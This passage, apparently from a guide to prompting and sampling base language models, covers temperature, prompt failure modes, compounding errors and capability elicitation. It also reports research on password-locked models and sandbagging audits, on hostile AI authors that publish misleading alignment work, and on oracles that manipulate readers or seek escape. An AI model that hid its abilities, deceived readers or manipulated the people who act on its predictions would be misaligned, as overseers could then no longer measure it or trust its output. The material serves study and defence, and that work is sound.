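Labels based on tests can also mislead because bad work sometimes passes, so a user who asks for a program that passes is relying on the quality of the tests. Li and colleagues manually checked 50 programs that had passed the tests in an early version of their dataset and found that 62% were wrong. Adding more tests reduced this to 4%.

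### Taking the most likely answer

A program can also get better answers from a model by changing how it samples. It does this with the temperature, τ, which turns the model's probability p(x) for each option into

p_τ(x) = p(x)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all the options y. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature increasingly favours the likely options. The URIAL tests used a temperature of zero.

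The effect depends on whether the authors make the same mistakes. The figures below give the chance of a correct answer. In the first two rows, every author who is wrong gives a different wrong answer, and each wrong answer has a probability of 1%. In the last row, all the authors who are wrong make the same mistake.

| Authors | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | Always the most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
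| 60% right, mistakes all different | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| 30% right, mistakes all different | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| 40% right, mistakes all the same | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the first row, the model is right every time even if no author is right about more than 60% of questions. The second row shows that the correct answer doesn't have to be the majority answer, as long as it is more common than any particular mistake. In the last row, a low temperature amplifies the mistake, as drawing more samples would if most of the solutions manual's authors made the same error.

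The table treats each answer as a single option, but a real program applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose 60% of authors are right but are split evenly among six different first words, giving each word a probability of 10%. If another 20% make the same mistake in the same words, the most likely first word leads to the mistake. Taking the most common of several full answers, as suggested for the ring, avoids this.

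AlphaCode does something similar with programs. It takes the programs that pass the sample tests, runs them on additional inputs, and groups those that give the same outputs. It then submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4% when the billion-parameter version wrote a million programs. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike. They also found that low temperatures worked best when the system wrote few programs and higher temperatures when it wrote many, since many near-identical attempts add little.

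### A chess model that beat its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a low temperature lets a model outperform everyone it learned from. The researchers trained three small models to predict the text of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The first model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The researchers then estimated each model's rating by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

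The first two models reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player in their training data, at a temperature of 0.001 but not at a temperature of 1. The third model never clearly exceeded 1500.

Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why the temperature matters. If each expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question, a model that reproduces their answers faithfully will get their average score, so it can't beat the best of them. At a low enough temperature, the model can beat the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would. This works, for example, when each expert knows a different subject and guesses at random on the others.

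In chess, the benefit of lowering the temperature came mostly from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

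The researchers attribute the third model's result to less varied mistakes among its players. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors alone don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. In positions that occurred often, the stronger groups' recorded moves were less varied. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it comes from only three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

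They also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that the method helps outside chess, but it doesn't show that those models outperformed the people who wrote their training text. Karan and Du later found that better sampling let base models nearly match models trained with reinforcement learning, which is further evidence that ordinary sampling leaves some of a model's ability unused.

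Askell and colleagues' worry is therefore justified for a model that samples faithfully from a fixed mixture of authors. It is too pessimistic if the program removes scattered mistakes, or if the model can combine parts of different records. Neither effect shows that a model can find ideas beyond human ability, and Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence of this. The limit also applies only to models trained purely on prediction, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that no person has written.

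## Finding out why a prompt failed and what it left unused

A base model may answer a question badly because it lacks the knowledge to answer well, or because the prompt led it to predict a document that would not contain a good answer. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the text after it often differs. To find the cause, a user can let the model continue for a page or two past the answer. If the solutions manual for the heated ring turns into a scene between two students, the model was predicting a story, and the mistake is only weak evidence about its knowledge of physics.

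### When the model predicts the wrong document

Hubinger and colleagues describe several failures of this kind. They were writing about future models asked for a solution to AI alignment, a much harder request, but the same failures can happen with an ordinary question.

The model may treat the prompt as fiction or parody. "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious prompt or an April Fools' post. The more impressive the described document is, the fewer real examples exist, and the larger the share of jokes among texts that open that way. Exaggeration, dialogue and punchlines in the continuation suggest that the model is writing fiction or parody. To check, the user can add a line such as "Filed under:" after the answer and see whether the model is more likely to continue with "Engineering" or "Humour". To fix the problem, the user can add details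 that a joke would probably lack. For the textbook, Hubinger and colleagues suggest technical reviews on other sites, signed statements from researchers, and evidence that the post did not first appear on 1 April. A solutions manual could include a dull list of corrections to the previous edition.

A model may also extend a prompt instead of answering it. Its training data contains prompts that people published online, so when text looks like a prompt, the model may continue it with another instruction or a blank example. A very improbable prompt carries the same risk, because the most likely explanation for it may be that someone wrote it to get an answer from a model. To check, the user can sample 20 continuations and count how many begin with an answer. The usual fix is to remove wording that only a prompt would contain and end the prompt where only the answer could follow.

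Hubinger and colleagues also considered training a second model to reject prompts that look artificial. They doubted this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can check whether two large primes multiply to give a certain 617-digit number, but perhaps nobody can find those primes. If a document ought to contain them, their absence would show that it is artificial. They expected developers to deal with the problem anyway, since a model that only lengthens prompts is of little use.

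Future dates fail for a simpler reason. Every training document dated after the data was collected is a forecast, a story or a misprint. The continuation may therefore be full of invented gadgets, or it may use "today" to mean the actual present instead of the future date. Changing only the date shows whether it caused the failure. Asking a model whether a date looks genuine is a poor check. The GPT-3.5 model that often rejected newspaper articles dated after 2022 also missed much plainer clues, accepting a report of success in midterm elections dated to a year without any and one about snow in New York in July.

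For most questions, a past date solves the problem. A real forecast would need a model trained differently. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training it on documents in chronological order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text. They note that most of this training would cover very short gaps in time, which may not prepare a model to predict decades ahead.

The model's own writing can also cause problems, because each sampled passage becomes evidence about who is writing. Hubinger and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI" and always took the most probable token, which produced several bland paragraphs. They then added the words "This article was written by", and the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly under the title instead, the model supplied the name Sophia. The essay may have become recognisable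 as machine writing, but such a line may also be more common at the end of machine-written articles. Post-training may also have made the model more likely to name an AI.

If a model predicts that it is reading its own output, almost any continuation is realistic, and the prompt no longer has much control over quality. The usual signs are repetition and stock chatbot phrases. The user can add the author line after the first page and again after the fifth to see whether the prediction changes. The simplest fix is to start again from the original prompt for each question, so that old answers don't accumulate. Predicting a different AI system with harmful aims would be worse, but that risk mostly arises when users ask for more than people could write.

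Finally, details that don't fit together can make a text look invented. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a video that subtly violates the laws of physics, which a model might continue as an animated film. A manual dated 2016 that cites a 2021 standard has the same problem. The continuation may include an explanation for the mismatch, or it may fit only one of the conflicting details. Removing details one at a time shows which of them matters.

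A prompt with fewer details has fewer ways to go wrong. For images, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the user condition on a second model's report that a picture contains a dog, rather than invent the picture, and leave the other details open. Similarly, a note that two instructors checked a manual is safer than an invented transcript of their discussion.

| The model predicts | Sign in the continuation | Check | Repair |
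|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or parody | Dialogue, exaggeration, punchlines | Add "Filed under:" | Use a plain title and details a joke would lack |
| More of the prompt | New instructions or blank examples | Count how many of 20 samples start with an answer | Cut instructions and end where an answer must follow |
| An invented future | Gadgets, or "today" used for the present | Change only the date | Use a past date |
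| A machine author | Repetition, chatbot phrases | Add an author line early and late | Restart from the original prompt |
| A text with contradictions | An explanation of the odd detail, or no mention of it | Remove details one at a time | Keep fewer details and make them agree |

The "Filed under:" and author lines give only hints. Laubrock's tests showed how badly models can do when asked directly who wrote a text. A change in the prediction after you edit the prompt is more useful than the prediction itself.

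### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A prompt can be the right kind of document and still lower the quality of the answer if it contains errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested this on Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. The researchers took 30 short programming tasks and wrote a solution to each with one subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then put three solved tasks before a new one, with either all three solutions correct or all three containing bugs.

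Across 158 tasks, Codex wrote fewer working programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so prompting it with the task alone understated its ability too.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) treats the result as unwanted imitation, because buggy code in real files is more often followed by further bugs, and a better predictor reproduces more of them. The researchers thought that confusion from strange input was unlikely to explain much, since public code is full of bugs like these. The larger models still wrote more correct code overall than the smaller ones, even after buggy examples, but the drop from their results after clean examples was larger.

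The mixture formula shows why the gap can grow as models improve. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and get 90% of tasks right, while the rest get 50% right. An ideal predictor gives the next solution an 84% chance of being correct after three correct ones and a 50% chance after three buggy ones. A weaker model that shifts its log odds that the programmer is careful only 40% as far as it should would give 77% and 55%. The gap is 34 points for the ideal predictor and 22 for the weaker model because the ideal predictor responds more to the evidence.

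Model size does not always make a difference. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared how often code models reproduce a known bug with how often they write its fix. The StarCoder2 models tended to write the bug, even when the fix was more common in their training data, and the versions with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved similarly. The test measured what models had learned in training and did not vary the examples in the prompt, so it doesn't contradict the Codex result. But it does mean a clean prompt won't remove every common mistake.

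Errors in the model's own output have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. But in the experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

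To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers report the same problem in agents on more realistic tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

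Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of producing a likely continuation. The models also worked out each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers. For the other models, removing old turns from the prompt helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

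*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the difficulty of each step matters. Qwen3 models kept an accurate written counter that went up by one each turn, but failed to keep the running sum accurate, because the sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition every time. The paper also cites work from 2025 in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

Making a model pause and reconsider, in the hope of stopping a chain of errors, is useful only where something needs checking, and a fixed rule can't identify those places. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base with 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, often just before checking a step, while the base model wrote it 0.3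 times. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points, such as after a formula where it was about to start a new heading, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

Correcting the document is safer than adding a warning. If an example contains a bug, the user should fix it before sampling, since a warning leaves the bug in place as evidence. When the model makes a mistake partway through its working, the user can delete everything from the mistake onward and sample again from there.

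### Why a good score is only a minimum

Even with a well-designed prompt, the score shows only what the model did with that prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits an ability if it does the task well with the prompt at hand, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so a prompt for translating from French may ask for a professional translator but may not include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

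To test elicitation methods, Greenblatt and colleagues needed models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming test, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. An ordinary base model can similarly write as a layperson until the prompt points to an expert, although nobody hid its knowledge on purpose.

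The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small number of examples. For programming and mathematics, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. The researchers had trained the model to answer those questions badly even after a correctly solved example in the prompt, so a user who relied on such an example would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

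Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got a similar result with more carefully hidden abilities. Prompting did not reliably reveal these abilities, but training on one correct demonstration did in every case. The training sometimes also raised the scores of models in which nobody had hidden anything. Those models' original scores may also have understated their ability, or the training may have taught them something new.

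Eliciting an ability and teaching one can be hard to tell apart. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with an unused ability can start from the same score as a model without it, and proposes measuring how many bits of useful information a model absorbs from the training examples. One demonstration can't contain the solutions to thousands of different problems, so if it raises accuracy on all of them, the model probably already had most of the ability. Improvement after thousands of demonstrations is weaker evidence that it did.

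Fine-tuning also requires good example answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on demonstrations from a weaker model, it outperformed the weaker model but did not reach its own full ability. If nobody can write good demonstrations, unsupervised elicitation is an alternative. Wen and colleagues tested it on the task of telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. A Llama 3 base model was right about 80% of the time, whether it used its own labels or the true ones. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, and their labels helped the model much less.

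According to the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), such methods can work because looking for answers that agree with one another keeps the model from fitting a few labelled examples too closely. But answers can agree for reasons unrelated to truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* used political statements that differed in accuracy and leaning. Most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Another test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on such tests.

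Of the three approaches, prompting needs the fewest resources and is the only one that leaves the model unchanged, but it is also the most likely to miss something. A user who can't fine-tune can still change how the program samples. Karan and Du's power sampling raises the probability of each whole text to a power, usually 4. Low temperature does this only one token at a time, which can give a different result.

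Suppose 40% of solutions start with "First" and are all identical, while 60% start with "So" and split evenly among three versions. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives 0.16 for "First" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "So", so "First" comes up 57% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the first words instead gives 0.16 for "First" and 0.36 for "So", so "First" comes up only 31% of the time.

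Calculating this exactly for real texts is impossible because there are too many of them, so the program approximates it by accepting or rejecting each revision of a draft according to its probability. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in mathematics, programming and science:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
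| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gains on MATH-500. Power sampling also generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that runs more than ten times faster and keeps the improvement.

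The gains may not extend to harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling raised three base models' scores on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement over always taking the most likely token. More answers ended in repetition, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

A one-word prompt did better on those problems. Opening the answer with "Alright" raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the 19.3% it reached after reinforcement learning. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This changed only 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%. The trained model supplied those tokens, so the result does not show that a prompt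 could have produced them.

Repeated attempts also reveal ability that a single score misses. In a larger run, the base model solved 10% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but 62% at least once in 256 attempts. The model trained with reinforcement learning did no better on that measure. Some of these successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

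### Comparing two prompts

A user who keeps improving a prompt needs to know whether a change really helped. Suppose prompt A answers 61% of 200 questions correctly and prompt B answers 66% of the same questions correctly. The evidence is in the questions on which they differ:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 110 | 12 |
| A wrong | 22 | 56 |

Switching to B gained 22 answers and lost 12. The other 166 questions cannot show which prompt is better, because both prompts got them right or both got them wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 34 changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

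(22 − 12)² / (22 + 12) = 100 / 34 ≈ 2.94

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that two equally good prompts would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives 12%. Neither figure is below the usual 5% threshold, so the user has not established that B is better. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about −1 to 11 percentage points.

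B is still probably the better choice if the two prompts cost the same. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the difference between them, such as a note about two instructors, makes answers more accurate. The same caution applies to experiments on whether telling a chat model that it is an expert helps.

Using the same questions for both prompts makes the test more sensitive. If a user compared 61% and 66% as if they came from two separate sets of 200 questions, the p-value would be about 0.30. Using more questions also helps. If B is really right where A is wrong on 11% of questions, and wrong where A is right on 6%, the user needs about 530 questions for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

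Trying many prompts can also make the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user tests 20 equally good prompts on these 200 questions, and any two of them differ on as many questions as A and B do. By luck alone, the best will probably score about 4 points above the average. The user should therefore use one set of questions to choose a prompt and another to measure its accuracy.

Sampling also adds noise. Across several runs by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, the average accuracy of the same base model on the same 120 problems ranged from 8.2% to 10.3%, even though each run used many samples per problem. Companies can also change a model without notice. When Hubinger and colleagues later repeated their prompt about the future of AI, the model gave a different text, although they again took the most probable token each time. It is best to run both prompts in the same period and sample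 several answers to each question.

McNemar's test no longer fits when each problem has several answers, because a model can get the same problem right in some samples and wrong in others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues instead drew problems at random from their set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between two methods on each new selection. They did this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the differences. Treating all the answers as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was, because 16 answers to one problem provide less evidence than answers to 16 different problems.

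After the test, the user should read the answers that changed. If nine of the 12 lost answers state that no solution exists, the unsolvable example in prompt B is probably leading the model to give that answer too often. Removing the example might correct those nine answers and keep most of the 22 gains. The user should then test the revised prompt on new questions, because it was adjusted to fit the old ones.

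## Asking for answers better than people could write

Thousands of people could have written a solutions manual, so a model that predicts one has many human authors to draw on. A user might instead ask for a text that hardly anyone could write, such as a cure for a disease that no laboratory has been able to cure. The mixture formula still applies, but most of the weight goes to the kind of author most likely to produce that text, which may not be a person.

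### Why an exceptional text points to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game was most likely the work of exceptional human players. By 2022, such a game had almost certainly come from a computer. Mathematics has since moved in the same direction, with AI systems writing some of the strongest proofs of 2026. A model trained on text from that year could reasonably predict that the next such proof came from an AI.

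In the formula, the prior for AI authors rises as more of the web is machine-written. The likelihood term for AI authors also rises as AI systems learn to write things that people can't.

A correct proof is correct even if an AI wrote it. The risk is that the model predicts the writing of an AI that is far more capable than people and has harmful aims. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now. People are very unlikely to find one that soon, so the document might instead come from a hostile AI that published something that looks like a solution to mislead readers. If the model gives this explanation the most weight, the misleading text is its most realistic continuation.

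A model can predict text from a hostile AI without having seen one in its training data, as long as it can represent the possibility that one exists, as people can. It also doesn't have to be as capable as the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher has only human abilities. Hubinger and colleagues pessimistically assume that merely reading such a text would be disastrous, but the rest of the argument doesn't need an assumption that strong.

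They also point out that the more likely hostile AI is to appear, the more help with alignment is needed, and the more dangerous it is to get that help by predicting the future. A user who wants the method to reduce the risk has to find a way to steer the model away from writing as such an AI would.

### A floor under safe requests

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a requested text comes from a hostile AI. Let h be the probability the model gives to such an AI existing, and p the chance that people would produce the text without it. If the AI would certainly produce the text, then

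P(hostile AI | text) = h / (h + (1 − h) × p)

Suppose h is 1 in 1,000. If people would produce the text with a chance of 1 in 100, the AI accounts for 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9% of cases. If the people's chance is 1 in 100,000, the AI accounts for about 99%. The last column shows the same requests for a model that considers a hostile AI a hundred times less likely:

| Chance that people would produce the text | AI's share if h is 1 in 1,000 | AI's share if h is 1 in 100,000 |
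|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 50% |

As the request becomes more ambitious, the people's contribution shrinks but the AI's stays the same, because an AI that knew what the user was looking for could arrange for it to appear. Once the probability that people would produce a text falls below h, the text therefore probably comes from the AI.

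The floor depends on the probabilities the model assigns, which may differ from the user's. A user might build a prompt around a war they consider quite likely, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it almost no probability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest first asking the model for its probabilities, which is easier for future events than for an imaginary version of the present.

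### Ways of making a human author more likely

The user could describe a world in which nobody can build powerful AI, by including news reports of a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, or of a nuclear war that enough alignment researchers survived to keep working for decades. But the prompt can supply only the reports, and an AI that already exists could have faked them. Suppose the disaster has a 1 in 50 chance of happening and would not slow the researchers down. The chance that people produce both the reports and the research then falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. If h, the chance that an AI produces the text, is 1 in 1,000, the probability that the text came from an AI rather than from people rises from 9% to 83%. The reports help only if the main danger is an AI that somebody would build later.

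A prompt can also make it more likely that any AI author is well-meaning, for example by stating that every major developer has adopted a safer way of building AI. This requires the user to know of a safer way, and someone who knew one could build that system instead. Hubinger and colleagues consider this approach more useful as a backup, in case a prompt meant to exclude AI authors fails.

Predicting the past lowers the floor itself. A model trained only on text up to 2015 would probably assign a much lower probability to a hostile superintelligence than a model trained on today's web, which is the difference between the table's two columns. However, the older model would lack everything written since 2015. A developer could instead train on all available text and ask about an imaginary past, but the training data would then include what really happened. If the data runs to 2022 and the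 prompt describes a nuclear war in 2020, the model may treat the document as fiction or as evidence of manipulation. It might also treat its own existence as a fixed fact and predict pasts in which a model like itself gets built.

Another approach is to divide a large project into small requests, each of which people could plausibly fulfil in a short time, but the risks add up. If each of 100 independent runs has a 1% risk of predicting a hostile author, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The runs may not be independent, however. If the model's predictions already reflect a fixed answer to whether hostile AI is likely, and only the user is unsure, either all the runs are affected or none are, and the overall risk stays at 1%.

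The user must not feed the result of one run into the next, because a year's worth of research is much stranger if it appears overnight than if it takes a year. If people have a 1 in 100 chance of completing each of two steps, they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both, and adding the second step raises the AI's share from 9% to 91%. This restriction rules out many schemes in which copies of a model build on one another's work.

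Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. Hubinger and colleagues doubt this would be enough. The model would learn from a few missed documents that some AI-written text gets through, and nobody knows how to control what a model learns about how its data was collected. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write text on its behalf, and that text would pass the filter.

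If a computer can check a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues saw little hope in this approach in 2023, because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI can be formally verified, and the checking software may have flaws. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make the approach look better for mathematics, but no such checker exists for a plan for a clinical trial or a treaty.

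None of these measures helps if the model treats its training data as the product of a simulation. A hostile AI in the future might run many simulations of a model's training to influence its predictions. A model that gave this possibility enough weight might predict that whoever is running the simulation will suddenly change the world, and its answers would reflect that prediction. Unlikely prompts increase the risk, because a convenient coincidence is easier to arrange in a simulation. This sets another minimum risk, which the user can't reduce by asking about the past, since a simulation can have a past too.

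A model avoids the problem if it has learned that its data comes from one particular process, in which people write web pages and a company collects them. It may never learn to keep track of simulations, because doing so would not help it predict ordinary text. But a model that searches very generally for explanations of its data would include simulations among them. Hubinger and colleagues think developers would have to look inside the network to find out which kind of model they have.

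### Asking only for what the model can do

The simplest remedy is to ask for less. If a model can write at best as well as a good engineer, asking it for work from the year 2100 won't improve the answer and makes it more likely to imitate an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "capability elicitation frontier" for the point where a user asks for exactly as much as the model can give.

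To find it, they suggest listing requests from most to least likely, measuring how well the model does with each, and stopping when the results no longer improve. In an invented example, a model solves 60% of a set of engineering problems when the prompt implies a competent engineer, 70% with a leading specialist, 74% with the best team in the world, and 74% with a team from 2100. The user should stop at the best team in the world.

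With this procedure, a score may stop improving only because the user has run out of good prompts, as Greenblatt and colleagues showed with password-locked models. Mistaking that plateau for the model's limit is at least a safe error for the person writing the prompt, though someone else may find a prompt that raises the score further.

As models improve, they pass through three stages. At first any prompt is safe, because the model has no dangerous abilities to elicit. Later, careful prompts can elicit dangerous levels of ability while the model still predicts people. After that, no known prompt is safe. Without special care, the second stage might end at the work of an ordinary person. Hubinger and colleagues hope to extend it to whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in about five years, and to use that work to align the next generation of models. They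 acknowledge that the method can't go further, because if a prompt asks for something no human society could do, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author.

Restricting a model to human authors causes problems even when people could write the answer needed. Written reasoning improves answers, but as AI systems get better at reasoning, excellent reasoning in a document becomes stronger evidence that an AI wrote it. The prompt therefore has to make clear that the reasoner is human. An assistant that works by predicting what a person would write will also say that it is a person, which is realistic but false. One remedy is to have a second model rewrite the assistant's replies as an AI would phrase them.

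### Predictions that change their own outcome

A prediction can also be harmful if people act on it. Suppose investors read a model's forecast that the stock market will fall. They sell, and the market falls. The forecast was accurate, but a forecast that it would rise might have been accurate too.

Pre-training doesn't determine how a model will handle the influence of its own predictions. Those predictions never affected the documents it learned from, so training didn't reward it for considering that influence or for ignoring it. A model might only make a rough guess about what other predictors will forecast, or it might look for a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once people have read it. Hubinger and colleagues consider the search for a fixed point the dangerous case, because the easiest outcomes to predict are stable ones, and these are not always good, since people are easier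 to predict when they are dead.

Users would refuse to act on a forecast that looked terrible, but this only favours fixed points that look good to users. Sometimes people would act on a bad forecast anyway. For example, each investor who expects a crash is better off selling, although all of them would prefer that nobody sold.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a solution for oracles trained by reward. They deliberately assumed the worst, namely that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the highest reward by escaping, and that some answer would persuade people to release it. In their design, the counterfactual oracle, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When there is no erasure, people read the answer, but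 the oracle has already shut down and gets no reward. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that is highest on average when the answer equals the expected value of F, such as −(F − o)². The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody saw that answer.

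An experiment tested the idea on a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an answer became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 with nobody reading the forecast, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. If that answer is made public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6, or 7.8. An oracle that looked for a fixed point would answer 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 is also 10.5. That forecast would come true only because people had read it. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden answers and stayed well above zero for public ones, as intended.

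*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want it to describe the accident that would happen without a warning, so that they can prevent it. If they succeed, the prediction was useful even though it turned out to be wrong. In this later design, the erasure happens only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to go unread.

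The counterfactual oracle works only for questions that an automatic system can score. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works, where the answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. For questions like these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. The list limits what any one answer can do, but answers from several such oracles could be dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone.

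A base model receives no reward when someone uses it, so the user has to describe the erasure in the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a document from a world where people had promised to ignore the model if a random number generator produced a certain number, and the generator then produced it. The model may assign some probability to a hostile AI having tampered with the generator. It may also predict that other AI systems are forecasting its answer and that people will read those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt would have to describe a world with no powerful AI at all, an even stricter condition than the one needed to avoid hostile authors.

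The difficulty remains even if the oracle has good intentions. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an oracle that advises someone defending against an attack. If the advice is good enough for the defender to sabotage the attacker first, the two have swapped roles, and it is no longer clear whom the oracle should help.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can already try some of these proposals, because some models are trained only on old documents. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Such a model should give almost no weight to the possibility that an AI wrote a text, since nobody then had read anything written by one.

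The filtering was difficult because old books contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. A program that looked for anachronisms removed many of them, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* reports that talkie's answers call another world war unlikely and describe people in 2026 still travelling by steamship and railway. The same model can do both because its output depends on the prompt, so a few answers that show no later knowledge can't prove that a dataset is clean. Removing every machine-written text from the modern web would probably be even harder.

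Training on old text also makes a model weaker. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on recent web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computing. It did better on standard tests, and leaving out questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 removed only about half the gap in knowledge. Some of the rest probably comes from bad scans. In their experiments, training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on transcriptions made by people, though simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Better scanning could therefore remove much of the disadvantage.

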